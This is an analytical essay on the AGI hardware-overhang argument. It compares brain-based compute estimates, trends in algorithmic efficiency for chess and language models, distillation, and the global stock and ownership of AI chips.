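In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gave a 75 per cent probability that a single high-end gaming computer of January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run a human-level AI at human speed. He gave an 85 per cent probability that a high-end gaming computer of 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or faster. By "human-level" he meant able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. His estimates assumed that the method had been widely known for about three years, giving developers time to make it efficient. The surplus of compute could be much smaller when the method is first discovered.

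Byrnes began with Carlsmith's count and chose values near the low end: 10^14 synapses, perhaps 0.1 spikes a second, and one FLOP each time a spike reaches a synapse. He then argued that a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm wouldn't need to simulate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them, which takes far more computation. In 2011 a programmer needed a 3-gigahertz computer to emulate a 1990 games console exactly, although the console ran at about 3 megahertz. Less exact emulators had played the same games on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s. Byrnes thought direct programming might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 100, but said he had no justification for that number. He therefore treated 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper limit, which is slightly more than the roughly 8.3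 × 10^13 FLOP/s an RTX 4090 can do.

The games console shows how much compute an exact copy can waste. But the people who wrote the rough imitations knew what the console was supposed to do, so they could tell which details to drop, and nobody yet knows enough about neurons to do the same. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were much less optimistic than Byrnes at the time. Their median estimate was that a human-level AI would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after the first demonstration, or about 3,600 of his graphics cards. Byrnes suspected that they were imagining a very large LLM rather than a new algorithm.

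Yudkowsky has suggested a much lower possible requirement than Byrnes. He said he wouldn't be surprised if people could eventually run AGI on a home computer from 1995, though he thought coming close might take a hundred years or more. If it took that long, the achievement would be weak evidence about how much hardware a new algorithm needs when researchers first find it.

### Memory and bandwidth

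Memory may be a tighter limit than arithmetic. A program that stored one byte for each of 10^14 synapses would need 100 terabytes. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, so storing that data alone would take more than 4,000 cards.

Byrnes argued that the brain stores far less information than its number of synapses suggests. He guessed that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly holds information that was also in a 2022 LLM, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip. He used the size of LLMs to estimate that this information would compress to about 10^10 bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10^11 bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes, which is one bit for every thousand synapses. Reaching that total would require permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years, a rate he thought was, if anything, too high.

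The brain might need so many synapses partly because it can't reuse them. An image-recognition program can apply the same edge detector to every part of a picture, but each small patch of visual cortex probably has to learn to detect edges separately. Synapses also do the brain's calculations while storing its knowledge, so a fact used in a thousand calculations might need a thousand synapses.

In June 2024 Byrnes weakened this claim after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories. Kim Peek reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, which might take 3 gigabytes even with good compression. Byrnes now felt much more comfortable with a limit of 100 gigabytes, or about 10^12 bits, but he kept his original probabilities. But the change matters, because 100 gigabytes won't fit in the card's memory. Even if it did, the card can read only about 1,000 gigabytes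 a second, so it could go through 100 gigabytes ten times a second, compared with a hundred times for 10 gigabytes. The card may still be enough, because a program could keep most of its knowledge in slower memory. People often need reminding of things they know, which suggests that most of what a brain stores plays no part in any given thought.

Cannell thought training a human-level AI would take about 1,000 GPUs because of memory rather than arithmetic. As Byrnes understood the objection, compressing the brain's knowledge would make it take more compute to use. Byrnes replied by comparing the cortex with GPT-3. If a tenth of the cortex does similar work to GPT-3, and a thought lasts 0.3 seconds, each thought uses about 3 × 10^12 FLOP. Byrnes estimated that one learning step in GPT-3 needs a tenth of that, despite its compact storage. The usual rule of six FLOP per parameter gives about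 10^12, which reduces GPT-3's advantage to a factor of three. This still counts against Cannell, but the comparison is very loose because it treats processing one word as equivalent to one human thought.

GPUs come close to their rated speed only on dense matrix arithmetic, in which the chip fetches a block of numbers from memory and uses each one many times. Brain activity is sparse, because at any moment most synapses have no spike arriving. A program that handled 10^14 spike arrivals a second and fetched one byte for each would have to read 10^14 bytes a second, a hundred times more than the card can. Updating every synapse every millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, would avoid this scattered reading but take 10^17 operations a second, nearly all of them wasted.

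These figures are for a program that copies the brain neuron by neuron. Someone who understood the algorithm might find a version that suits GPUs, as the transformer does, which is partly why it succeeded. But we can't be sure that an unknown algorithm would have such a version. Even if one copy needed a thousand cards, a thousand copies could need fewer than a million. If the copies shared the same stored knowledge, the cluster could fetch each number once and use it for all of them.

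### One lifetime of training

Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at 10^14 FLOP/s does about 10^23 FLOP by age 30. Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s gives 10^24, and his range based on counting spikes gives 10^22 to 10^26.

In 2025, a commenter replying to Byrnes estimated that a human lifetime takes roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and that this much compute would cost about $200,000 at the time and about $30,000 five years later. Developers already use far more to train a single model. Outside researchers estimated that xAI trained Grok 4 in 2025 with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 5,000 lifetimes at 10^23 FLOP each and more than the top of Carlsmith's range. Companies rarely disclose these figures, and some later models have probably used more.

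So if an algorithm learned as much from each FLOP as Byrnes thinks the brain does, thousands of organisations could afford to train it. Existing methods learn far less from each FLOP. GPT-3's training compute was about the same as the commenter's figure for a human lifetime, yet the model couldn't do most of what an adult can.

In 2025 Byrnes made the stronger claim that something like one gaming card would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch as well as run it. He expected training to take a thousandth of the compute developers were using for LLMs in 2022. GPT-4, trained mostly in that year, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so he was predicting about 2 × 10^22. At 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, one RTX 4090 would need almost eight years for that. It would need 38 years for the full 10^23 FLOP, since it runs at about the speed Byrnes assumes for the brain. Using the card's faster, less precise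 arithmetic could shorten both times by a factor of a few.

Byrnes conceded that training on one card might take many months, but he expected researchers to use something like ten H100 data-centre GPUs. Ten would take a little over three weeks at their peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s each. By his estimates, training is therefore much more practical on a small rented cluster than on a gaming computer. This hardly matters for the overhang argument, because a great many people can rent ten GPUs.

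Memory makes training on one card harder still. In another of his 2024 corrections, Byrnes wrote that a learner needs much more storage than its final knowledge takes up. While learning, it has to keep track of many possible ideas about the world, most of which turn out to be wrong. A developer can discard the wrong ones afterwards and compress the rest, so a system that fits on one card once trained might need many cards during training.

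### Why Cotra's estimates are so much larger

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She assumed that developers would use the methods of 2020. One of her estimates started from the compute a brain uses over a human lifetime, which she put at 10^24 FLOP. She multiplied this by about 1,000 because she expected artificial learners to be less efficient than brains, then ruled out the lowest values, which raised the median to about 10^28 FLOP. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, she gave this estimate a weight of only 5 per cent, and gave a combined 65 per cent to three far larger estimates based on the behaviour of neural networks.

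| Estimate | Training compute in FLOP |
|---|---|
| One lifetime at 10^14 FLOP/s (Byrnes) | 10^23 |
| One lifetime at 10^15 FLOP/s (Carlsmith's central figure) | 10^24 |
| Grok 4, trained in 2025 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Cotra, lifetime | 10^28 |
| Cotra, neural network, short horizon | 10^32 |
| Cotra, neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 |
| Cotra, neural network, long horizon | 10^37 |

The neural-network estimates come from a formula that can be written as

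training compute = F × H × N

*F* is the compute the model uses per second of human-equivalent experience, which Cotra set at about 10^16 FLOP. *H* is the "horizon", the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. The horizon is very short for predicting the next word, but might be months for learning to run a company. *N* is the number of horizon-length pieces of experience the model needs. In neural networks, *N* rises with the number of parameters, which Cotra expected to be about 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

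Cotra's short horizons run from 1 second to 1,000 seconds. With a horizon *H* of 30 seconds, a total of 10^32 FLOP means that *N*, the number of pieces of experience, is about 3 × 10^14, or roughly one per parameter. The model would therefore need 10^16 seconds of experience, which is about 300 million years, compared with 30 years for a person. This compute estimate is 10^8 times larger than the lifetime estimate of 10^24 FLOP. Cotra's larger allowance of compute for each second accounts for a factor of 10, and the extra experience accounts for a factor of 10 million. Longer horizons increase the experience further.

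The dispute is therefore much more about how much experience a learner needs than about how fast the brain computes. LLMs need far more experience than people do. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse claim that LLMs learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people. Comparing amounts of text gives a similar figure. Someone who hears and reads 20,000 words a day gets through about 150 million in 20 years, while developers train leading models on tens of trillions of words and word fragments. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models, because people also learn from seeing and doing, and no person knows as many facts as an LLM. The gap in compute is smaller. Training Grok 4 took about 5,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime, assuming 10^23 FLOP for the lifetime.

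In an earlier essay, *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Byrnes argued that Cotra's data requirements apply to neural networks, and that a learner using the brain's algorithm should need about as much experience as a brain does. Cotra had objected that if a lifetime of compute were enough, some rich company would already have built transformative AI. DeepMind had used about 10^23 FLOP over 14 days to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II. Byrnes replied that no company could have built transformative AI this way because nobody had found the necessary algorithm.

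Byrnes also objected to Cotra's factor of 1,000. She had based it partly on comparisons in which human technology typically uses ten to a thousand times as much energy as its natural counterparts. Byrnes thought this counted the same inefficiency twice. He estimated that a computer doing 10^15 FLOP/s might draw 200 kilowatts, while the brain needs 20 watts, so converting the brain's work into FLOP already includes a penalty of 10,000. He is right about the hardware, but the factor of 1,000 can also allow for a learning method worse than the brain's, which the conversion doesn't include. Byrnes excluded that possibility by assuming that researchers would find the brain's own method, an assumption he said he wasn't arguing for.

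Cotra's larger estimates were of what the methods of 2020 would need, so they don't rule out a better algorithm. Her short-horizon figure also now looks high for a lot of useful work. Training Grok 4 took about a 200,000th of 10^32 FLOP, and LLMs already do long programming tasks. Cotra had expected some of this, and named routine coding and customer service among the jobs short-horizon models could probably do. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a later analysis that found she had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute, a measure that includes better algorithms as well as more hardware.

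### What the lifetime calculation leaves out

The lifetime figure counts compute only from birth, so it leaves out the structure that evolution built into the newborn's brain. It is enough only for a learner with an equally good starting point.

Byrnes thinks a small team could find most of this structure by trial and error, or get it from neuroscience. Cotra considered the possibility that developers would have to search for the equivalent of the genome. She assumed about as many adjustable parameters as the genome has bytes, with years of experience needed to test each version. Her median estimate was about 10^33 FLOP, a billion times her raw lifetime figure. That seems too pessimistic if researchers can learn from existing brains and test parts of a design separately. But if they have to rediscover even part of the starting structure by testing designs over whole lifetimes, the lifetime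 figure is far too low.

Researchers would probably also go through failed experiments before the first success. At $200,000 each, 100 training runs of a full lifetime would cost $20 million and 1,000 would cost $200 million. A large company could afford either, but few others could. Byrnes suggested in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* that one or two full runs might be enough, along with many smaller studies. His example was GPT-3, which he believed OpenAI had trained at full size only once, after using smaller models to choose the settings.

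OpenAI could do this because language models improve quite predictably as they grow. Byrnes expects his new kind of AI to look unimpressive until shortly before it overtakes people. If he is right, small experiments would be a much poorer guide to large ones, and researchers might need many full-length runs. These would count as discovery compute, so they would affect who could find the algorithm and when. They may also help explain why nobody has found it yet, because if the search requires many experiments on the scale of a human lifetime, it has been affordable for only a few years.

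### Is the brain already near a physical limit?

The brain might also be nearly as efficient as physics allows, in which case no algorithm could do the same work with far fewer resources. Cannell argued for this in a 2022 essay. He reasoned that a machine must use well above the theoretical minimum energy per bit to work reliably, and that moving signals takes even more. Allowing for both, he thought the brain was close to the limit for a computer of its size and power. He also thought its circuits compared well with the best artificial ones, and concluded that an AI on ordinary hardware would not improve on the brain by many orders of magnitude.

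Carlsmith cites a 1998 study by Simon Laughlin and colleagues, which estimated that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times as much energy as thermodynamics requires. Cannell's case therefore depends on whether the energy used to move signals is unavoidable. Byrnes, replying to a forecaster who had made a similar argument, pointed out that an axon uses energy along its whole length just to carry a bit from one place to another, without doing any computation. Other critics noted that optical fibres carry bits much further for the same energy. Fibres are far too thick to replace the brain's wiring one for one, so this refutes a universal limit more clearly than it refutes Cannell's claim about compact machines built from ordinary wires.

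A limit on the energy of each operation also doesn't determine how many operations a task needs. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano observed that a program can play chess much better than any human while using far less computation than an insect's brain. He thought a mind as small as a crow's might conceivably do science better than people if it were designed for science. He recognised that chess is a poor guide to science, but people had once thought that chess, too, took all their intelligence.

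Premise 2 requires only a machine that comes reasonably close to the brain on hardware people can afford. An RTX 4090 draws about 450 watts, more than twenty times as much as a brain, and at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour the electricity costs about 7 cents an hour. If Cannell is right about efficiency, a new algorithm is unlikely to run on a 1995 home computer. But if it needed several of these cards, or even a thousand, they would still cost little compared with the data centres that companies already own.

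## How far better algorithms have reduced the need for hardware

Estimates based on the brain concern an algorithm that nobody has found, but known algorithms give some idea of how much compute a discovery can save. The overhang argument depends on a discovery that cuts the compute needed for a very wide range of tasks by several orders of magnitude, more or less at once.

Better algorithms saved a factor of about 43,000 on the planning benchmark from the first section, which is a saving of the right size. Martin Grötschel, an expert in optimisation, supplied the benchmark to the US president's science advisers for their 2010 report, *Designing a Digital Future*. The problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988, and took about a minute with those of 2003. Grötschel also estimated that algorithms for mixed integer programming, a related kind of planning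 where some quantities must be whole numbers, improved by a factor of about 30,000 between 1991 and 2008. Spread evenly, that is a factor of 1.8 a year, slightly slower than the yearly doubling in the first benchmark.

One benchmark like this proves little, partly because the result depends heavily on the choice of problem. The calculation would have taken 82 years in 1988, so the old algorithms handled this problem badly. The new ones would probably have saved much less computation on a plan small enough to solve in 1988. The advisers also wrote that progress in speech recognition, translation and chess is hard to quantify, because it consists of better answers as much as faster ones. Progress on most of what people want from AI is hard to quantify for the same reason.

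A single invention can reduce the computation needed by several orders of magnitude if the problem is exact and large. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies in about n log n steps instead of n^2. That is about 100 times fewer steps for 1,000 samples and about 50,000 times fewer for a million. But the method does one precisely defined calculation, and people who wanted to speed up a different one had to find another method.

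Such inventions also seem to have become rarer. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021), a survey of many families of algorithms, counts 23 new families in the 1970s, when researchers also improved 34 per cent of existing ones. Both figures fell in later decades. Some algorithms may already have been as good as theory allows, and researchers may have found the easy improvements first. The first algorithm in a family was often a brute-force method, which left a lot of room for improvement. A field that still relies on brute force could therefore see large gains, and some people would say machine learning is such a field.

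### Chess on a 1994 desktop computer

Chess is closer to AI than production planning is, and ratings measure how well programs play. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, it used 30 processors and 480 chips built specially for chess. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a forum user examined how well a modern chess program would have played on old machines. The user simulated 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, a 2016 program that runs on ordinary processors, and slowed-down copies of itself and older programs. The user then used old speed tests to find which year's computers could search positions as fast as each slowed-down copy.

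Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 at 68 million instructions per second. A 486 processor from 1994 could run about 70 million, so with the right program, an ordinary desktop computer could have matched the world champion three years before a supercomputer did. The experimenter estimated that the largest gap between old and new programs was a little over ten years of hardware progress, or two to three orders of magnitude of compute. The gap was smaller on the slower computers of the 1980s, where no program could search very far.

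So chess had a large hardware overhang in the 1990s. It didn't end in a sudden jump, because nobody found the better program in one step. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes fairly regular progress since the first complete chess program in 1951.

Later tests showed that the size of the gap depends on where one measures it. When the experimenter repeated the work in 2021, halving the thinking time lowered Stockfish 8's rating by only 14 points on fast hardware but by far more on slow hardware. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, from the same year, describes the reverse test. Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games to the current Stockfish, so the gap between them could not be measured. The experimenter then compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. The old version needed about 32 times as much compute to play as well as the new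 one, or a factor of 1.5 a year. Good home computers had become about eight times faster over the same period. That much extra compute closed between 30 and 50 per cent of the gap, depending on the rating list, and better algorithms accounted for the rest. All these games lasted 30 seconds or less, so the figures might differ for slower games.

The experimenter also tried Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network. On a slow processor from the 1990s, it needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to play equally well, and some old machines couldn't have run its larger networks at all. This slightly weakens the overhang argument, because Leela is much more like a general learner than Stockfish is.

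A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argued that running modern programs on old computers doesn't separate the effect of clever ideas from the effect of cheap computers. Researchers find most improvements by trial and error, the commenter said, and would never have run many of the experiments if computers had stayed expensive. On this view, a 1994 computer could have run Stockfish 8, but the programmers of 1994 couldn't have developed it. An overhang would still be possible, because the computing used to discover an algorithm doesn't use up the hardware available to run it, but the need for so many experiments helps explain why the gains came gradually.

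### Yearly gains in language models

For language models, researchers mostly estimate progress from the records of published systems. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues started from a scaling law, a formula for how a model's error falls as the model and its training data grow:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here *L* is the error in predicting text, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the amount of training data. *E* is the error that would remain however large *N* and *D* became, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods have the same effect as increasing *N* and *D* by fixed percentages every year. Suppose a year of progress has the same effect as multiplying *N* by *g* and *D* by *h*. A developer can then reach the same error with *N/g* parameters and *D/h* data. Training compute is roughly proportional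 to *N × D*, so it falls by a factor of *g × h*.

They estimated that factor at about 3 a year, using hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. This estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Another estimate Ho worked on, in 2025, gave about 6 a year, with a range of 2 to 50 across families of models. It included some of the gains from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason. Two other ways of analysing the data gave 10 and 20.

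In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, reported much faster progress. He measured catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance falls after a model first reaches that level. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, he fitted a line through the models that had reached the score with less training compute than any before them. The median line showed the compute needed falling by a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted by his confidence in each line gave a factor of about 60. His overall guess for the following year was a factor of 20, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

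The lines varied widely, from a factor of 2 a year for one score to almost 30,000 for another, which was based on less than seven months of models. A critic in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that the result depended on a few models whose makers had used compute wastefully. When Scher removed two of them, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that this objection was wrong, but still thought the method exaggerated progress, because newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks and to reason at length before answering. Long reasoning moves some of the compute from training to running. Even so, the critic predicted that the compute needed for one high score would fall nearly thirteenfold in the next year, which is not far from Scher's median.

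Small samples can produce absurd rates. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. As a yearly trend, that would be a factor of 5^12, or 244 million. But this compares two companies' practices and is weak evidence of what the field learned in a month. Statistical models fill gaps in the data with assumptions, which can also distort the result. Ho's 2024 estimate assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could lower the estimated rate of progress by as much as a factor of nine.

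Ho's best guess is now that algorithmic efficiency improves about tenfold a year, including gains from post-training, but he finds this hard to reconcile with how the models themselves have changed. At that rate, efficiency would have improved about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet their designs are fairly similar.

Better training data explains part of the measured progress in algorithms, and Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that it explains most. Developers used to train models on almost unfiltered web pages, but they now filter the pages heavily and add text written by other models.

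Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested the idea directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public training method and a public collection of text, then trained small models with different combinations of the two. With 10^19 FLOP, a little over a day's work for one GPU in the running example, the newer text was worth a factor of 12 and the newer methods a factor of 3.7. The newest method and text together improved on the oldest pair by a factor of only 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may help small models more than large ones, which can absorb a lot of poor text. Many changes to the methods were also designed to make large training runs possible, and a small experiment can't detect that benefit.

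The table shows how long a thousandfold saving would take if each rate continued.

| What the estimate covers | Saving per year | Time for a thousandfold saving |
|---|---|---|
| Small training runs, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 15 years |
| Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 6.3 years |
| Ho's 2025 estimate | 6× | 3.9 years |
| Catch-up, 2023–2025, median | 16× | 2.5 years |
| Catch-up, 2023–2025, weighted average | 60× | 1.7 years |

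Even at the fastest rate, the saving takes about 20 months, and it begins only after someone has used the full amount of compute to reach that level of performance. By then, people already know that an AI with those abilities is possible. In the overhang argument, however, the first such AI appears on a small amount of hardware.

### Gains that depend on scale

All these yearly rates rest on the assumption that a saving is the same for small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the largest savings probably vary with the size of the run. The paper investigated the sources of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's first study estimated for 2012 to 2023.

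They first took a small transformer and replaced its modern parts with older ones, one at a time, measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most changes made a difference of less than a factor of 2. Together, all the changes they tested, including the earlier switch from the LSTM to the transformer, reduced the compute a small model needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so their effects partly overlapped. Including other people's estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better data, brought the total to about 76, still nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

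The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. For both, the error above the unavoidable minimum followed a power law:

error above the minimum = k·C^(−a)

where *C* is the training compute and *k* and *a* are constants for each design. If two designs have the same *a*, the better one saves the same factor at every size. If the newer design has a larger *a*, its advantage grows as developers use more compute. Suppose, for example, that the saving doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A design that saves a factor of 5 at 10^16 FLOP will save a factor of 320 at 10^22 FLOP, even if nobody improves it in the meantime.

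The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at an error level that was easy to reach and by 29 at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this to a factor of about 77 at the amounts of compute developers used in 2017, and to 352 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023. Developers gained another factor of 3.7 by correcting a rule that, until 2022, had led them to make models too large and train them on too little text, a mistake that mattered little in small runs. All other improvements added a factor of 2.6. The total is about 3,360, or a factor of 2.1 a year, and on a logarithmic scale 88 per cent of it comes from the two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the run. At 10^16 FLOP, by contrast, all the progress of about a decade might come to a factor of 20, less than the improvement in chips.

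The 2023 figures are uncertain because they extrapolate five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM experiments, which used less than about 10^17 FLOP, and a small error in either exponent would change them a lot. Researchers have also put much more work into tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Earlier studies disagree about whether a network's design affects the exponent, although one on speech also found that transformers improved faster than LSTMs. The claim that progress has been slow at small scale has better support, because Patel and Han also found modest gains using different methods and at least a hundred times as much compute.

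If the pattern holds for future discoveries, a breakthrough on a small machine is less likely, because the new algorithm would save much less there than in a data centre and its discoverer might not notice that it was special. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), notes that finding the mistake about model size took many very large training runs. An algorithm could even do worse than its rivals in small tests and overtake them only at a scale its inventor couldn't afford.

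However, "small" here means unusually small. One GPU in the running example does 10^16 FLOP in under two minutes. Ten H100s, the cluster Byrnes thinks might be enough to train a human-level AI, would need only about 15 days at peak speed to do the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP at which the transformer's advantage is several hundredfold. The study is therefore good evidence against a discovery on a laptop but much weaker evidence against one on a modest rented cluster.

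Scale dependence could also make a late discovery more abrupt for anyone with a lot of hardware. By the team's extrapolation, if nobody had invented the transformer until 2023, the first company to try it at full size would have cut the compute it needed by a factor of 352 at once, compared with 77 in 2017. Both figures compare the transformer with a basic LSTM, which developers would probably have improved in the meantime if they had no transformer. The transformer is the closest modern AI has come to the discovery in the overhang argument, and it saved less than two orders of magnitude of compute when it appeared.

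Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer and the correction to model size, better learning algorithms have cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 10 since 2018. He takes this to suggest that researchers who adopt a new approach soon get close to the best efficiency it allows. If so, a completely different kind of AI might also become efficient soon after its discovery, without years of small improvements. He admits that one case is not strong evidence. LLM developers also had large teams and ample compute for testing, which a small group with a new idea would lack.

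### Cheap models and expensive teachers

*The Price of Progress* (2025), another study by Gundlach and colleagues, found that the price of running an AI that reaches a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Competition and better chips account for some of this drop. When the researchers looked only at open models, which anyone can download and host, and adjusted for cheaper hardware, they attributed a factor of about 3 a year to algorithms.

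The best models that fit on one gaming card are not far behind the leading models. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that an RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives the lag as a year or less. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives a newer figure of four months, dated May 2026, but this covers open models of any size, many of which are much too large for one card. The real gap may be larger than these estimates suggest, because developers of small models often tune them to well-known benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* puts open models of all sizes 4 to 6 months behind on public tests, but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with secret questions.

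These results support the part of premise 2 about running compute. An ability that needed a data centre last year can often run on a desktop computer this year. The results are much weaker evidence about training compute, because many small models learn from large ones. In this method, called distillation, the large model writes examples or grades answers, and the small model learns to imitate it. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the yearly fall in running costs that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms.

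DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97 per cent of the ability of its teacher, BERT, with 40 per cent fewer parameters. Training it took only 3 per cent as much compute as training BERT, but anyone starting from nothing would have to train BERT first, for a total of 103 per cent of BERT's compute. Counting only DistilBERT's training would give a saving of more than thirtyfold, and Epoch AI notes that estimates of progress usually count only the student's share. Distillation also reduces the compute needed for existing abilities without making new ones available. If the largest model so far took 10^25 FLOP, distilling it doesn't show anyone how to build a more capable model with the same 10^25.

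This matters less for a future discoverer than it might seem, because the teacher models already exist. Someone with a new learning algorithm could train a model on the output of today's LLMs without repeating their training. The new model might then acquire all of their knowledge with fairly little compute. To go far beyond them, it would have to learn things that aren't in their output, and its makers would have to supply the compute for that.

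A small model trained without a teacher would be better evidence, since its training compute would include nearly all the work of learning. Nanochat, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is fairly close to this. After three hours of training on eight H100s, which costs about $73, it matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Byrnes roughly divides this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 2.5 from software that uses the chips more fully, and 5 from better learning algorithms. Nanochat still had some indirect help from a large language model, because the people who assembled its training text used the model's ratings to decide which web pages to keep.

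## How much idle hardware there is, and whether it can be used

Premise 3 of the overhang argument is that the hardware a new algorithm needs already exists many times over and that people can use it. This hardware includes idle machines, such as a gaming computer whose owner is asleep, and busy ones that their owners could divert to more valuable work, such as a data centre used to select advertisements. Whoever discovers the algorithm can also buy new chips or rent time on other machines. Using an idle machine costs little more than the electricity, diverting a busy one costs whatever it was earning, and renting costs the market price, which rises when many people want the same chips.

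### The world's stock of AI chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, tracks how many AI chips the five largest designers have delivered. Epoch AI bases its figures on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and thinks most of them could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. It converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's 8-bit operations per second by those of Nvidia's H100. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the H100 can do 1.979 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, about twice its speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

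Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total AI computing capacity sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, or 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Companies take weeks or months to install chips, so if the delay is three to six months, about 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total sold would reach about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, or 10^23 FLOP/s.

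These chips would probably be an overhang in AI Impacts' sense. The chips sold by the end of 2025 would run 40 million copies of a human-level system if each copy needed 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure. They would run 400 million copies at Byrnes's figure of 10^14, and 400,000 at 10^17, the top of Carlsmith's range. Uncertainty about the algorithm therefore matters far more than uncertainty about the number of chips.

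The totals leave out gaming cards, the most obvious kind of commodity hardware. Suppose the world has 100 million of them, averaging 10^13 FLOP/s each (both figures are invented). Together they would supply 10^21 FLOP/s, a fortieth of the AI chips' total, or perhaps a tenth if the cards also used less precise arithmetic. If those guesses are roughly right, gaming cards matter less for their combined speed than because millions of people own them and could each try a new algorithm without asking permission.

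### Who controls the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the largest users of compute for advanced AI, rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025 of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents used by OpenAI, 1.6 million by Google DeepMind, 1.2 million by Anthropic, 1 million by Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million by xAI. These add up to 6.1 million, between 38 and 51 per cent of the AI compute that was running. Most of the rest was probably busy too, because companies also use AI chips to recommend posts and advertisements, generate images and sound, and run smaller developers' language models.

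The largest group of completely idle AI chips may be those still waiting to be installed, about 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. These chips can't run programs until they are installed, though, and the wait is getting shorter. The cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to bring hardware into service in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year.

The chips that are running might have some spare capacity. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 40 per cent of the stock, could generate between 6 and 20 billion tokens (words or word fragments) a second with a large open model, if the requests were short or of medium length. Worldwide use was about 5 billion tokens a second, including text that the models only read. But this comparison leaves out training and research, which took about half of OpenAI's compute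 in 2025, and outsiders don't know how large the companies' models are. Demand also seemed to be growing about tenfold a year, and capacity only 3.4-fold. The price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, which suggests that owners didn't have many idle chips to rent out.

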